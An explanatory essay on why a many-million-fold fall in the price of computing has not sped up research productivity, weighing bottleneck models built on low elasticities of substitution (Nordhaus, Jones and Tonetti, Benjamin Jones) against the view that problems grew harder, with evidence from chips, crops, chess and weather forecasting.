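# What the growth of cheap computing and the fall in research productivity show about bottlenecks in research

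## The two records: cheaper computing and falling research productivity

Economists who study long-run growth treat research as a kind of production. Its inputs are people, equipment and existing knowledge, and its outputs are new ideas, such as better seeds, denser chips, new drugs and new ways of running a factory. Since the 1970s, the price of one input, computation, has fallen many million-fold, but as far as economists can measure, the flow of new ideas has not sped up to match. The reasons matter more now because AI may make reasoning much cheaper, as earlier computers did with arithmetic, and people who forecast AI's effects look to the past half-century for guidance.

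The Stanford economist Charles Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that someone with a desktop computer now has about 100 million times more transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work, than people had in the 1970s. Yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, and US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year, as it has for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) considers what someone in 1970 would have predicted if told how cheap computing was about to become. That person would probably not have predicted another fifty years of 2% growth.

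Jones argues that computers took over only part of the work. They invert matrices (a routine and once laborious step in statistics and engineering) at enormous speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. That may well be right, but other explanations are possible, and a count of transistors measures neither the price of computing nor how much calculation researchers use. Economists have compiled more exact records of both computing and research productivity.

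### The price of computation

The longest computing record is in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007). He gathered price and performance data on 253 devices, from early mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006, and calculated how many standard computations each could do per second and what those computations cost. He assigned a computing power of one to a person with a pencil who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. The cost is the purchase price, spread over the machine's life, plus running expenses, in constant dollars.

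No single task can be used to compare machines across 150 years, so Nordhaus linked several measures into one index. He used the speed of addition for the early devices. For computers built between the Second World War and about 1975, he used a formula that combines memory, word length, calculation time and the time taken to get data in and out. For later ones, he used benchmark programs that computer scientists wrote to compare machines. Large errors could build up in such an index over a trillion-fold change, so a colleague checked it by running a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary Dell computer. The machine was 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation by this direct test, close to the index's figure of 410 billion.

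Between 1850 and 2006 the real price of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, nearly all of it after the early 1940s. For the period Jones has in mind, the relevant figures are decade medians. The price of a million units of computing power fell roughly 4.3 million-fold, from about $0.0006 on the median machine of the 1970s to about $0.00000000014 on the median machine of 2000 to 2006. Four or five more doublings of what a dollar buys would bring the factor to 100 million, so Jones's figure of 100 million is about the right size for prices as well as for transistors.

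Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, extended the series to 2014 and estimated that the cost had fallen by an average of 53% a year since 1940, a figure he kept in the published article of 2021. In the 2007 study he stated all his rates on a logarithmic scale, which differs greatly from ordinary percentages when change is fast. His rates there for shorter periods, 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% afterwards, average about 50%, so the 53% is almost certainly logarithmic too, meaning that the price fell by about 41% a year and halved roughly every 16 months. If 53% were an ordinary percentage, the price would have more than halved every year, and the total fall over 74 years would be more than ten million times larger.

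The series has gaps that matter for research. It leaves out software, networks, and input and output devices, and its benchmark programs do not weight tasks by their economic importance. Nordhaus thinks the series on balance understates the fall in the price of computing, since a modern machine does things that no earlier machine could do at any price. He also noticed that the processor accounts for a small part of a computer's price. In late 2005 a Pentium processor cost $218, and the Dell desktop built around it cost $809. The difference paid for disks, ports, software, assembly and a case. Even within the computer, other parts improved more slowly than computation. Government price indexes, which try to track the whole machine, fell roughly 20% a year from 1969 to 2004, while the price of computation alone fell about 51% a year over nearly the same period.

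The best recent figures are for AI chips. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* covers 24 types sold from 2023 through 2025 and weights each by the money spent on it. On average, performance per dollar rose about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. It rose almost not at all until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. One Blackwell chip, the GB300, costs about 5.5 times what Nvidia's P100 cost in 2016, after inflation, and has about 200 times the performance.

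Nordhaus's long-run rate, turned round, comes to about 70% more computation per dollar each year, so the recent pace for AI chips is somewhat slower than the historical average. I would not lean on the comparison much

Nordhaus priced whole computers and included their running costs, while Epoch AI counted only the price of the chips and used the peak speeds on their specification sheets. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a longer chart of graphics processors, has the same limits as Epoch AI's figures, because it uses theoretical peak speed and purchase price and omits electricity, cooling and buildings.

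The price of an AI model's answers has fallen much faster than the price of the underlying arithmetic. In *The Price of Progress* (2025, revised March 2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about five- to ten-fold a year for frontier models. The record of cheap machine reasoning covers a few years, compared with many decades for cheap calculation.

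### What research productivity measures

The standard account of the research side is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is a growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. The growth rate can be for a single technology, such as the density of transistors on a chip, or for the whole economy's total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the labour and capital that produce it. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which gives how many such workers the money could hire.

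The identity can be used to test theories of growth. Many growth models contain an idea production function, a rule that links research effort to new technology, of the form Ȧ/A = αS, where A is the level of technology, Ȧ/A its growth rate, S the number of researchers and α a constant. If the rule holds, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever, and a permanent increase in their number permanently raises the growth rate. Since α is research productivity, we can test the rule by checking whether research productivity stays constant.

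Research productivity has fallen in the United States as a whole. In the 2017 working-paper version of their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured it by dividing TFP growth in each decade by the effective number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing national spending on research and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. From the 1930s to the 2000s the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold, about 4.3% a year, and research productivity fell by a factor of 41, about 5.1% a year. Most of that fall comes from the increase in researchers, while slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two. TFP growth recovered enough in the 1990s to raise research productivity slightly, but research productivity still fell eight-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s.

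Research productivity can appear to fall in national totals even when it is constant for each product. Suppose the economy keeps adding new kinds of product and spreads its researchers across them. Each product might keep the same number of researchers and improve as fast as before, while the total number of researchers rises and the economy's growth rate stays the same. In the late 1990s, several growth theorists used this argument to defend the idea that research productivity is constant. Bloom and his co-authors therefore studied individual technologies, where progress and research effort are easier to see.

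Computer chips are the best-known case Bloom and colleagues studied. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held for nearly half a century, but they found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The growth rate barely changed, so research productivity fell by about the same factor, or 6.8% a year. Computing became cheap partly because of this growing research effort, and chip design needed many more researchers even though chip designers had better access to fast computers than most people.

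Research productivity for seed yields fell by about 5% a year, but the pattern differed by crop. Matt Clancy notes in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this evidence, that research effort on corn and soybeans rose at least six-fold, or more than twenty-fold counting only breeding and genetic engineering, without a matching rise in yield growth. For cotton and wheat, roughly constant effort brought roughly constant yield growth over long periods.

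For medicine, Bloom and his co-authors compared the years of life saved from a disease with the number of publications or clinical trials about it. They found a decline in research productivity for cancer and heart disease similar to that for seeds, although in some periods, mostly before 1990, productivity held steady or rose.

The evidence from companies is broader but cruder, because it measures innovation by growth in sales, market value, employment or revenue per worker, which many other things also affect. On these measures, research productivity fell in more than 85% of the listed US firms in the sample, by around 10% a year on average. Clancy reports that Boeing and Hünermund found a similar decline among German firms and a steeper one among Chinese firms, while Miyagawa and Ishikawa found declines in manufacturing in five rich countries and mixed results in information services.

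Research productivity here measures proportional gains, so it can fall while discovery continues, and even while each researcher discovers as much as before in absolute terms. Clancy's illustration is a cook who invents one new recipe a year. With ten recipes in the book, that is 10% growth, and with a hundred it is 1%, though the cook is just as productive. Chips are a stronger example, because each researcher's absolute contribution has grown. Forty years of Moore's Law is twenty doublings, or about a million-fold increase. The last doubling adds about 524,000 times as many transistors to a chip as the first, so if it takes 18 times as many researchers, each of them still adds about 29,000 times as many as a predecessor did. Each further percentage point of growth, however, now takes more researchers. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether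 exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

Under this measure of effort, spending on computers counts as the number of people that money could have hired, however fast the machines are. Faster machines at the same price therefore leave measured effort unchanged, and if they helped, the help should appear as higher research productivity. Economists dispute whether this treatment is right, but under these definitions, research productivity fell while each research dollar bought far more computation.

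### Complements, substitutes and the CES formula

Whether a large increase in one input raises output depends on how easily that input can replace the others. Two inputs are substitutes if a producer can readily replace one with the other, as a bakery might replace gas ovens with electric ones. They are complements if each needs the other, like ovens and flour. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. Inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. If computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers' time, a laboratory that keeps its output fixed will raise its ratio of computing to researchers by about 5% if σ is 0.5, and by about 20% if σ is 2. When σ is below 1, the laboratory also spends a smaller share of its budget on computing as it gets cheaper, because the extra computing it buys doesn't offset the lower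 price.

Economists usually build this into a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. For computing C and the work of researchers R it reads:

Y = [a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·R^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output and a is a weight between 0 and 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = C^a · R^(1−a). With equal weights (a = 0.5) and one unit of each input, output is one unit. If computing then doubles while the number of researchers stays the same, and σ is 0.5 (so ρ is −1), output rises to 1/(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1), which is 1.33. The table shows output for other values of σ, and for a 100 million-fold increase in computing.

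| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output when computing doubles | Output when computing grows 100 million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | about 170 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1.46 | about 25 million |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 1.50 | about 50 million |

Doubling the amount of computing gives similar output in each case, so it would be hard to tell σ = 0.5 from σ = 2 with ordinary data on ordinary changes. The history of computing interests economists largely because the change was big enough for the differences to show. The table also shows that the ceiling on output varies widely among values of σ below 1. With σ at 0.5, output can never exceed 2, however much computing the laboratory has. With σ at 0.9, the ceiling is 512.

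For Nordhaus, the central question about information technology and growth is how easily information can substitute for the other inputs an economy needs: materials, energy and labour. If it substitutes easily, ever cheaper computing can make growth accelerate without limit; otherwise, further improvements in computing eventually stop mattering. The bottleneck models of economists such as Jones and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to a long list of tasks, some done by machines and some by people.

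How much a 100 million-fold increase in computing raises research output depends on the weight a as well as on σ, so the lack of a comparable rise in research does not by itself show that the two are strong complements. Suppose computing starts with a weight of 0.05, which in a competitive market would be its initial share of the research budget. If σ is 0.5, the increase raises output by about 5%. If σ is 1, where the inputs are not technically complements, it raises output about 2.5-fold. Over fifty years that is less than 2% a year, which a gradual increase in the difficulty of research could easily hide. Bloom and his co-authors suggest something like this for chips, where a huge expansion of research may itself have used up the easier ideas. Nobody has observed the same half-century without computers, when research productivity might have fallen much further.

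The pattern may show bottlenecks, or computers may have helped a good deal while the problems grew harder. It is also unclear whether a conclusion about calculation applies to reasoning. In Jones's example, the scarce input is the person who decides which matrix to invert. An AI system that could make that decision well would add to the supply of researchers (R in the formula) as well as to computing (C). A low elasticity of substitution between calculation and researchers would then be a reason to expect more from such a system.

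## The case that research is held back by tasks computers do not do

Research consists of many tasks. Computers have become extremely good at some of them, but the pace of discovery may depend on the ones people still do, such as deciding which matrix to invert. If so, computing could become another million times cheaper without making much difference. The idea goes back to William Baumol, an economist who studied in the 1960s why some services keep getting more expensive. Charles Jones (2025), in slides for a talk, presents it as the idea that an economy's growth is limited by the things it needs but struggles to improve, however good it gets at everything else.

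### Nordhaus's principle

In the most general version of this argument, Nordhaus says that fast progress in computing need not lead to fast economic growth, because "the economy does not run on bits alone." It also needs labour, energy and materials, so cheaper computing will keep contributing to growth only if information can readily replace them.

His model of production has two inputs. One is labour, which grows slowly or not at all. The other is information capital, meaning computers and software, which improves quickly and which the economy can make more of. The growth of output is then a weighted average:

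growth of output = (share of information capital) × (growth of effective information capital) + (share of labour) × (growth of labour)

How these income shares change as computing gets cheaper depends on σ. When σ is below 1, the share of information capital shrinks towards zero, so its fast growth adds less and less to output growth. Eventually output grows only as fast as labour, and output per person stops growing. When σ is 1, the shares stay constant and growth is steady. When σ is above 1, the share of information capital rises towards one, and growth keeps accelerating because the economy can turn its output into more information capital.

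Nordhaus found the last case so surprising that he simulated it to check for a mistake. With σ at 1.25, a fixed labour force and information capital improving by 10% a year, growth became explosive after about 70 years, and by year 80 wages were rising 200% a year. US productivity has shown no such acceleration. TFP in private business grew about 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, and slightly more slowly after 1990 than before. But Nordhaus does not regard faster productivity growth as a sharp test, since it could have other causes, and so could its absence. Growth in his simulation also took about 70 years to become explosive, so a few decades without acceleration cannot rule this case out.

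### Machines that improve and tasks that change hands

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, replace the two inputs with a long list of tasks. Their paper is a draft, and they warn that its numbers may change. Total output is a CES combination of the output of every task:

Y = Z·[∫ αᵢ·Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

Here Yᵢ is the output of task i, αᵢ is its importance, and Z covers every source of productivity outside the tasks. The tasks are complements, which the paper calls "weak links". If all tasks were equally important and every task but one were done in unlimited amounts, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

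Within a single task, by contrast, a machine or a person can do the whole job, and a firm picks whichever is cheaper. As machines improve, one eventually becomes as cheap as a person at some task and the firm switches to it, which Jones and Tonetti call automation. The switch itself adds nothing to productivity, because the two cost the same at that moment. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the person hardly does. Jones and Tonetti think a college graduate today is probably not much better at inverting matrices without a computer than a graduate in 1950 was.

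The model also settles an old puzzle about how to count a better computer, by treating it as a rise in the productivity of machines at the tasks computers already do. A better computer does not make people better at the remaining tasks, although they may earn more because their work is now the scarce part.

From this set-up Jones and Tonetti derive an equation for the growth of TFP:

TFP growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (how much faster machines improve than people)

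The baseline combines people's own improvement with the growth of Z. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline is at most −0.1% a year, capital's share averages 0.35, and machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying that gap by capital's share and adding the baseline gives roughly 1.2% a year, which matches the growth of total factor productivity (TFP). Nearly all of that growth comes from machines improving faster than people.

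That second term would fade if machines only got better at the tasks they already did, because capital's share of income would shrink, as in Nordhaus's model. The steady transfer of new tasks to machines kept it up. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

To see how much the transfer mattered, they calculate what would have happened if it had stopped in 1950 and machines had kept improving at their historical rate, but only at the tasks they already did. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, compared with an actual 42%, and 87% of the TFP growth since 1950 would have disappeared. If automation had instead stopped in 1987, retail trade and software would each have lost half of their later TFP growth, car manufacturing 57%, and computer manufacturing 20%. These losses are smaller partly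 because the starting date is later.

On this account, seventy years of better machines would have done little for growth if the machines had not taken on new tasks. That fits the history of general-purpose technologies. Electricity, engines and computers all took over tasks, in research as well as in factories, and US growth stayed near 2%. In slides from May 2026, Charles Jones allows that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing.

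The 87% figure is much less certain than the reasoning behind it. Jones and Tonetti had no records of which tasks machines did in each decade, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one by each date. They call this measurement heroic. If they halve the resulting rate of automation, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and a freeze would remove very little TFP growth. In the January version of their paper, the gap was at least five points and the freeze removed essentially all TFP growth.

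The authors also assume that tasks are complements, so the exercise does not test whether they are. They set σ at 0.3. When they try 0.1, the lost growth falls to 57%, and when they try 0.5, it rises to 134%, which means that TFP would have declined. The freeze does more harm when bottlenecks are weaker because the authors infer the speed of machines from the growth that actually happened, and with a higher σ the same growth implies faster machines.

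Their case for a low σ draws on studies of how readily firms replace labour with capital, which nearly always find an elasticity below 1. One survey of this literature argues for an average of 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These figures include the effect of moving tasks from people to machines, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower still. Their other evidence is that the share of national income that pays for computers has fallen since 2000. This is decent evidence about firms in general, but it covers tractors and buildings as well as computers, and very little of it concerns laboratories.

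If σ is as low as they think, even perfect machines would have modest effects while doing only some of the tasks. If software became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where s is software's share of the economy, about 2%. That is a gain of 2% if σ is 0.5, and less than 1% if σ is 0.3. If machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, output would rise by about 19% with σ at 0.3, but would more than triple with σ at 0.75. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in tasks that make up 95% of the economy would raise output only about 3.6-fold.

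### Two simulated futures

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Jones and Tonetti assume that the same mix of tasks produces ideas and ordinary goods, so laboratories and factories automate to the same degree. They also assume that ideas get harder to find, at a rate taken from Bloom and his colleagues. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, the same percentage growth takes eight times as much research. The model includes both bottlenecks and harder problems, so an economist can accept both.

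In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines keep the 3.6-point lead they have had in private business. Growth speeds up slowly, reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. Jones and Tonetti run three variants, in which machines eventually take over every task, approach that point without reaching it, or never do the last 3% of tasks. The variants look the same for the next 75 years, but in the long run the first ends in explosive growth and the last in growth of about 0.5% a year.

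In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. In Jones's May slides, growth in 2040 is 13%. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. The model produces this result, which is not a forecast, because nothing limits its feedback once machines can do every essential task.

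The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) accepts most of this framework but still predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. It argues that Jones gets slow growth almost entirely from his low elasticity (0.2 in the version it discusses), and that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to reach that point around the end of this decade. That date is a guess about robotics that growth accounting can't test. But the two simulations partly support the argument, because they use the same σ and growth in 2040 is still several times higher in the one where machines improve and take over tasks much faster.

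### Better machines on a fixed research budget

Jones and Tonetti's historical results are about the whole economy. The model closest to the question of research productivity is in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones. It also has complementary tasks, some for machines and some for people, but these tasks are parts of a research project, and a laboratory divides a fixed budget among them to make the most progress.

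Suppose that machines take a share s of the budget and then become λ times more productive per dollar. The tasks they do now cost 1/λ of what they did before. The cost of a unit of research falls too, by an amount that depends on σ, and the same budget buys correspondingly more:

progress multiple = (1 − s + s·λ^(−b))^(−1/b), where b = 1 − σ

A small improvement in machines, say 1%, speeds up research by s%. When σ is below 1, s shrinks as machines improve, so each further improvement applies to a smaller part of the laboratory's costs.

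If a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and σ is 0.5, making the machines ten times better raises progress 1.68-fold. Making them a hundred times better raises it 2.04-fold and cuts their share of the budget to about 5%. Even infinitely good machines would raise it only 2.25-fold. The laboratory would then get its machine tasks done for free and could spend its whole budget on people. It could hire 50% more of them, which accounts for a factor of 1.5. The other factor of 1.5 comes from having as much machine work as it could use. The gains were smaller in Jones and Tonetti's software example because nobody could move the savings elsewhere.

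Machines probably account for less than a third of research spending. In the United States and other rich countries, labour takes about two-thirds, but the rest also pays for buildings and materials. Benjamin Jones therefore considers a second case, in which AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks and equipment such as telescopes and particle accelerators does the others, which lowers the ceiling to 1.44. He finds that far larger gains become possible if machines also take over most of what researchers now do.

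All of this depends on σ, and he gives several reasons to think it is low in research. One comes from the history of computing. His computer can invert a matrix in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly as fast. He says much the same of telescopes and microscopes, which extend human sight almost without limit, and of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which transformed one step in drug design without greatly speeding up the whole process.

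He also has a direct estimate from an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which fitted a production function of this kind to hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found complements in every field, with a median σ of about 0.5. This is the best estimate available for research itself, but it comes from differences among the people on a team. How well a strong researcher makes up for a weak colleague may be a poor guide to how well cheap computing makes up for scarce researchers.

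Amdahl's law, a computer science rule about program speed, points to the same value by analogy. If a program spends 5% of its running time on steps that can be sped up, making those steps infinitely fast would make the whole program only about 1.05 times as fast. The law applies to a program with a fixed list of steps, but a laboratory can change its list. When simulation becomes cheap, engineers can simulate more designs and build fewer prototypes, and a higher σ represents this kind of substitution.

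The argument from mistakes is weaker than it looks. The economist Michael Kremer named his theory of production after the O-rings of the space shuttle Challenger, the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the shuttle in 1986. Conversable Economist explains the theory as saying that the most fragile or least replaceable part of a complicated process limits the whole. Research has many steps where one failure ruins everything, but that would also be true if σ were equal to 1, in which case there is no ceiling on what better machines can add. The Challenger disaster shows that a task can be indispensable, but not that abundance elsewhere soon stops helping. To test that, we need evidence from a case where something did become abundant.

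### Fifty years of cheaper computing in the formula

Computing is such a case. Suppose, as an illustration, that a research budget in the early 1970s devoted a round 5% to computing, and that a dollar's worth of computing became 100 million times more productive at a steady rate over the next fifty years. Assume also that the budget, wages and difficulty of the problems stay fixed. Benjamin Jones's formula then gives the following results, with σ = 1 calculated as the limiting case, λ^s.

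| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Progress after 25 years (computing 10,000 times better) | Progress after 50 years (computing 100 million times better) | Average speed-up per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.11 times | 1.11 times | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 1.9% |
| 1.25 | 4.4 times | about 1,250 times | 15% |

The gain in the first row is slightly higher than the 5% in the earlier example with the same starting share, because here the laboratory uses its savings on computing to hire more researchers. Nearly all of the gain comes within 25 years, and the second 10,000-fold improvement adds almost nothing.

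The last row shows why economists find the historical record suggestive. If computing could replace researchers' other inputs even moderately well, a constant research budget would now buy about 1,250 times as much progress as it did in the early 1970s. Progress per dollar would have risen 4.4-fold in the first 25 years and more than 280-fold in the next 25, and by the end it would be growing by more than a third every year. Computing would by then take up about 84% of the budget. No field of research as a whole is known to have gone through anything like this.

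Harder problems could have hidden a 1,250-fold gain in progress per dollar from computing only if they had become some 10,000 times harder, since measured US research productivity fell about eight-fold. They would also have had to get harder at an increasing rate, to match the growing benefit from computers. That would be a remarkable coincidence, and a σ below 1 explains the missing speed-up without it.

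The same calculation is much less useful for distinguishing between the first two rows. To produce the eight-fold fall, problems would need to have become about 20 times harder at σ = 1 and about nine times harder at σ = 0.5. Neither figure is absurd, and the aggregate record does not favor either. Even a σ slightly above 1 may be hard to exclude, since at 1.1 the formula gives a gain of about 10.5-fold, or just under 5% a year. The absence of an explosion is good evidence that computing is not an easy substitute for the rest of research, but much weaker evidence for the strong complementarity, with σ at 0.3 or 0.5, on which the low ceilings depend.

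### What the comparison takes for granted

The 1,250-fold figure depends heavily on computing's starting share of the budget. If that share was 1% in the early 1970s rather than 5%, the gain at σ = 1.25 would be about 16-fold.

The result depends just as heavily on λ. The figure of 100 million refers to raw calculation, which improved much faster than computers as a whole. If prices had fallen 20% a year for fifty years, about the rate in government indexes for whole machines, a dollar would now buy about 70,000 times as much computer, and the gain at σ = 1.25 would be just under ten-fold. A sceptic could fairly reply that slow progress in the rest of the machine is itself a bottleneck, and one reason fast processors helped so little. But that bottleneck is inside computing, where engineers might remove it, and is weak evidence about whether the people who use the machines are a bottleneck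 too.

The formula also assumes that computers did the same set of tasks throughout, but since the 1970s they have taken over much of the work of searching the literature, drawing figures and running instruments. That should have produced more progress than the table shows, so the assumption favors those who doubt the bottleneck reading, and the missing speed-up becomes harder to explain unless tasks are complements. Yet new tools can also create new work for people. Benjamin Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall on particle physics, where computing transformed central tasks but people kept doing a large share of the important ones. A physicist in 1970 did not have to manage petabytes of data. Jones and Tonetti's model cannot easily represent such work because it keeps the list of tasks fixed and treats every invention as a new way of doing something people have always done.

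Some of what looks like a bottleneck in the record could be the result of computers having helped, because faster research uses up the accessible ideas sooner and leaves harder ones. Benjamin Jones's multiples describe the immediate effect of better machines, with the state of knowledge held constant. His full model includes a term, φ, for how progress so far affects the next step, and he cites evidence that for economic growth and for Moore's Law, a burst of better machines would speed up progress more at first than in the long run.

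## The case that computing helped while problems grew harder

A competing explanation is that computers greatly increased research capacity, but the remaining questions are harder than the ones already answered. If so, researchers need better computers just to keep up their old pace.

In *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), a Slate Star Codex post responding to the findings of Bloom and colleagues, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that we should expect exponentially growing inputs to produce only steady progress. If economic growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers, a 25-fold increase since 1930 would have taken it from 2% a year to 50%, which he considers absurd. He favours the explanation that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. One man found phosphorus in his own urine in the 1670s, while making element 117 took an accelerator in Tennessee, a nuclear reactor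 and a second accelerator in Russia, and a worldwide team of theorists to confirm that it had existed for a few milliseconds. Alexander doubts that a shortage of geniuses or a decline in universities could explain the pattern, since he sees it as far back as ancient Greece, and in marathon records too.

Alexander's argument is about researchers, but it also applies to computing, another input that grew exponentially. His older examples also suggest that a field can absorb huge increases in effort even when no computers are involved. But he concedes that calling the pattern normal doesn't explain it. Progress could follow the same straight line whether a field's problems are getting harder or the field lacks some essential input.

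Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, applies the idea to computing in *Scientific stagnation*, a set of notes on diminishing returns. He finds it quite plausible that harder problems could offset exponential growth in computing power and leave things much as they are. He adds that little can be predicted from this alone, because difficulty may grow exponentially but so do the resources devoted to research, and the outcome depends on which grows faster.

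His notes also quote work by Benjamin Jones on another way research can get harder. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers must learn more before they can add to it. Jones estimated that great scientists and inventors typically began active research at about 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at about 31 by its end, and that their productivity beyond middle age did not rise to compensate. An economist could describe this as problems getting harder or as a bottleneck in human learning that computers have done little to relieve.

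### One record and two unknowns

The difficulty of choosing between the two readings shows up in a simple equation:

research productivity = research capacity × (1 / difficulty)

Research capacity here means how much a given research effort could achieve if problems stayed equally hard. Suppose measured research productivity fell tenfold over fifty years, roughly the fall recorded in the US. Benjamin Jones's formula gave three gains in capacity, one each for low, medium and high elasticities, and the table shows how much harder problems must have become under each.

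| Gain in research capacity from computing | Implied rise in difficulty | Implied rise per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.11 times | about 11-fold | 4.9% |
| 2.5 times | 25-fold | 6.7% |
| 1,250 times | 12,500-fold | 21% |

All three rows fit the same record, because growth data measure only the combined result. The third row would require a remarkable coincidence, but the first two differ by less than two percentage points a year. More decades of data would not distinguish them, since difficulty changes by an unknown amount each decade. An economist could assume that difficulty rises at a constant rate and then look for bends in the productivity trend, but the answer would depend on that assumption.

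The same problem affects estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' figures combine the rise in difficulty with whatever help computers gave. If computers helped a lot, the difficulty rose faster than those figures indicate.

Better evidence would come from a problem that stayed the same while computing grew. The rules of chess have not changed since the first chess programs, and predicting tomorrow's temperature is roughly the same task as in 1972.

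### Five fields where computing is easy to count

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied both of these problems, along with the board game Go, protein structure prediction and oil exploration. Most earlier research had measured computing by what firms spent on it, but Thompson, Ge and Manso counted the calculations. They used positions examined per second for chess, processor speed for Go, and the capacity of whole computer systems for weather and oil. For proteins, they multiplied the number of processors by their speed and running time.

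They then compared computing with a measure of performance in each field. For chess and Go they used the Elo rating, which ranks players by their results against each other. For weather they used the average error in temperature forecasts by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). For proteins they used a 0-to-100 score for how closely a predicted structure matches the one measured in a laboratory. For oil they used the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that succeeded, after removing the trend over time.

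| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Growth of computing per year | Variation in performance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 38% | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 95% | 49% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | error lower by 0.30 to 0.36°F | 51% | 73% to 94% |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points | 145% | 87% |
| Oil (BP) | 43 percentage points | 70% | 85% |

These are large contributions, but they took enormous increases in computing. NOAA's average error in temperature forecasts three days ahead fell by roughly half, from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. At the growth rate in the table, its computing power rose about 100 million-fold over those years.

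Returns to computing diminish partly because each further improvement can require many times more calculation. If each chess player has ten possible moves per turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing. A chess program needs no laboratory, patients or new observations, so returns to computing can diminish steeply without a shortage of any physical input.

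The returns to computing also look steeper in some units than in others. The Elo scale is logarithmic, with a lead of 400 points corresponding to odds of about ten to one, so a gain of 242 points roughly quadruples a program's odds against a fixed opponent. Exponential growth in computing raised chess programs' ratings linearly but their odds exponentially. The other measures have fixed limits, since temperature errors cannot fall below zero and protein scores cannot exceed 100.

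The percentages in the last column need more caution because they come from comparing performance with computing, and any two series that rise over time tend to correlate. Thompson and colleagues also tested whether changes in computing went with changes in performance from one observation to the next. On that test, computing explained 3% of the variation in chess, 24% in Go, 18% in oil and 37% in three-day weather forecasts. They found no statistically reliable effect for forecasts four to seven days ahead. This test may miss some of computing's effect, since programmers may need years to exploit a new machine, but the results suggest that the 49% to 94% range reflects shared trends more than computing's effect on performance.

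Their main argument for a causal effect rests on experiments within the fields. Before buying a larger computer, NOAA runs its model for longer than usual and checks whether the forecast improves. These tests are good evidence that computing helps, but they don't show what share of the total improvement came from computing alone. In an interview with Adam Zewe for MIT News, *Q&A* (2022), Thompson said that forecasters must constantly redesign their algorithms to use machines 10 or 100 times as powerful. The improvement credited to computing therefore includes a good deal of human ingenuity, which a bottleneck theorist would count as a separate, scarce input.

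The study also doesn't settle how much computers helped research in general. It covers fields where computing matters a great deal, and it measures the quality of forecasts and game play, not the flow of new ideas per researcher. Its equation assumes an elasticity of 1 between computing and other inputs, so it cannot test whether the true figure is lower.

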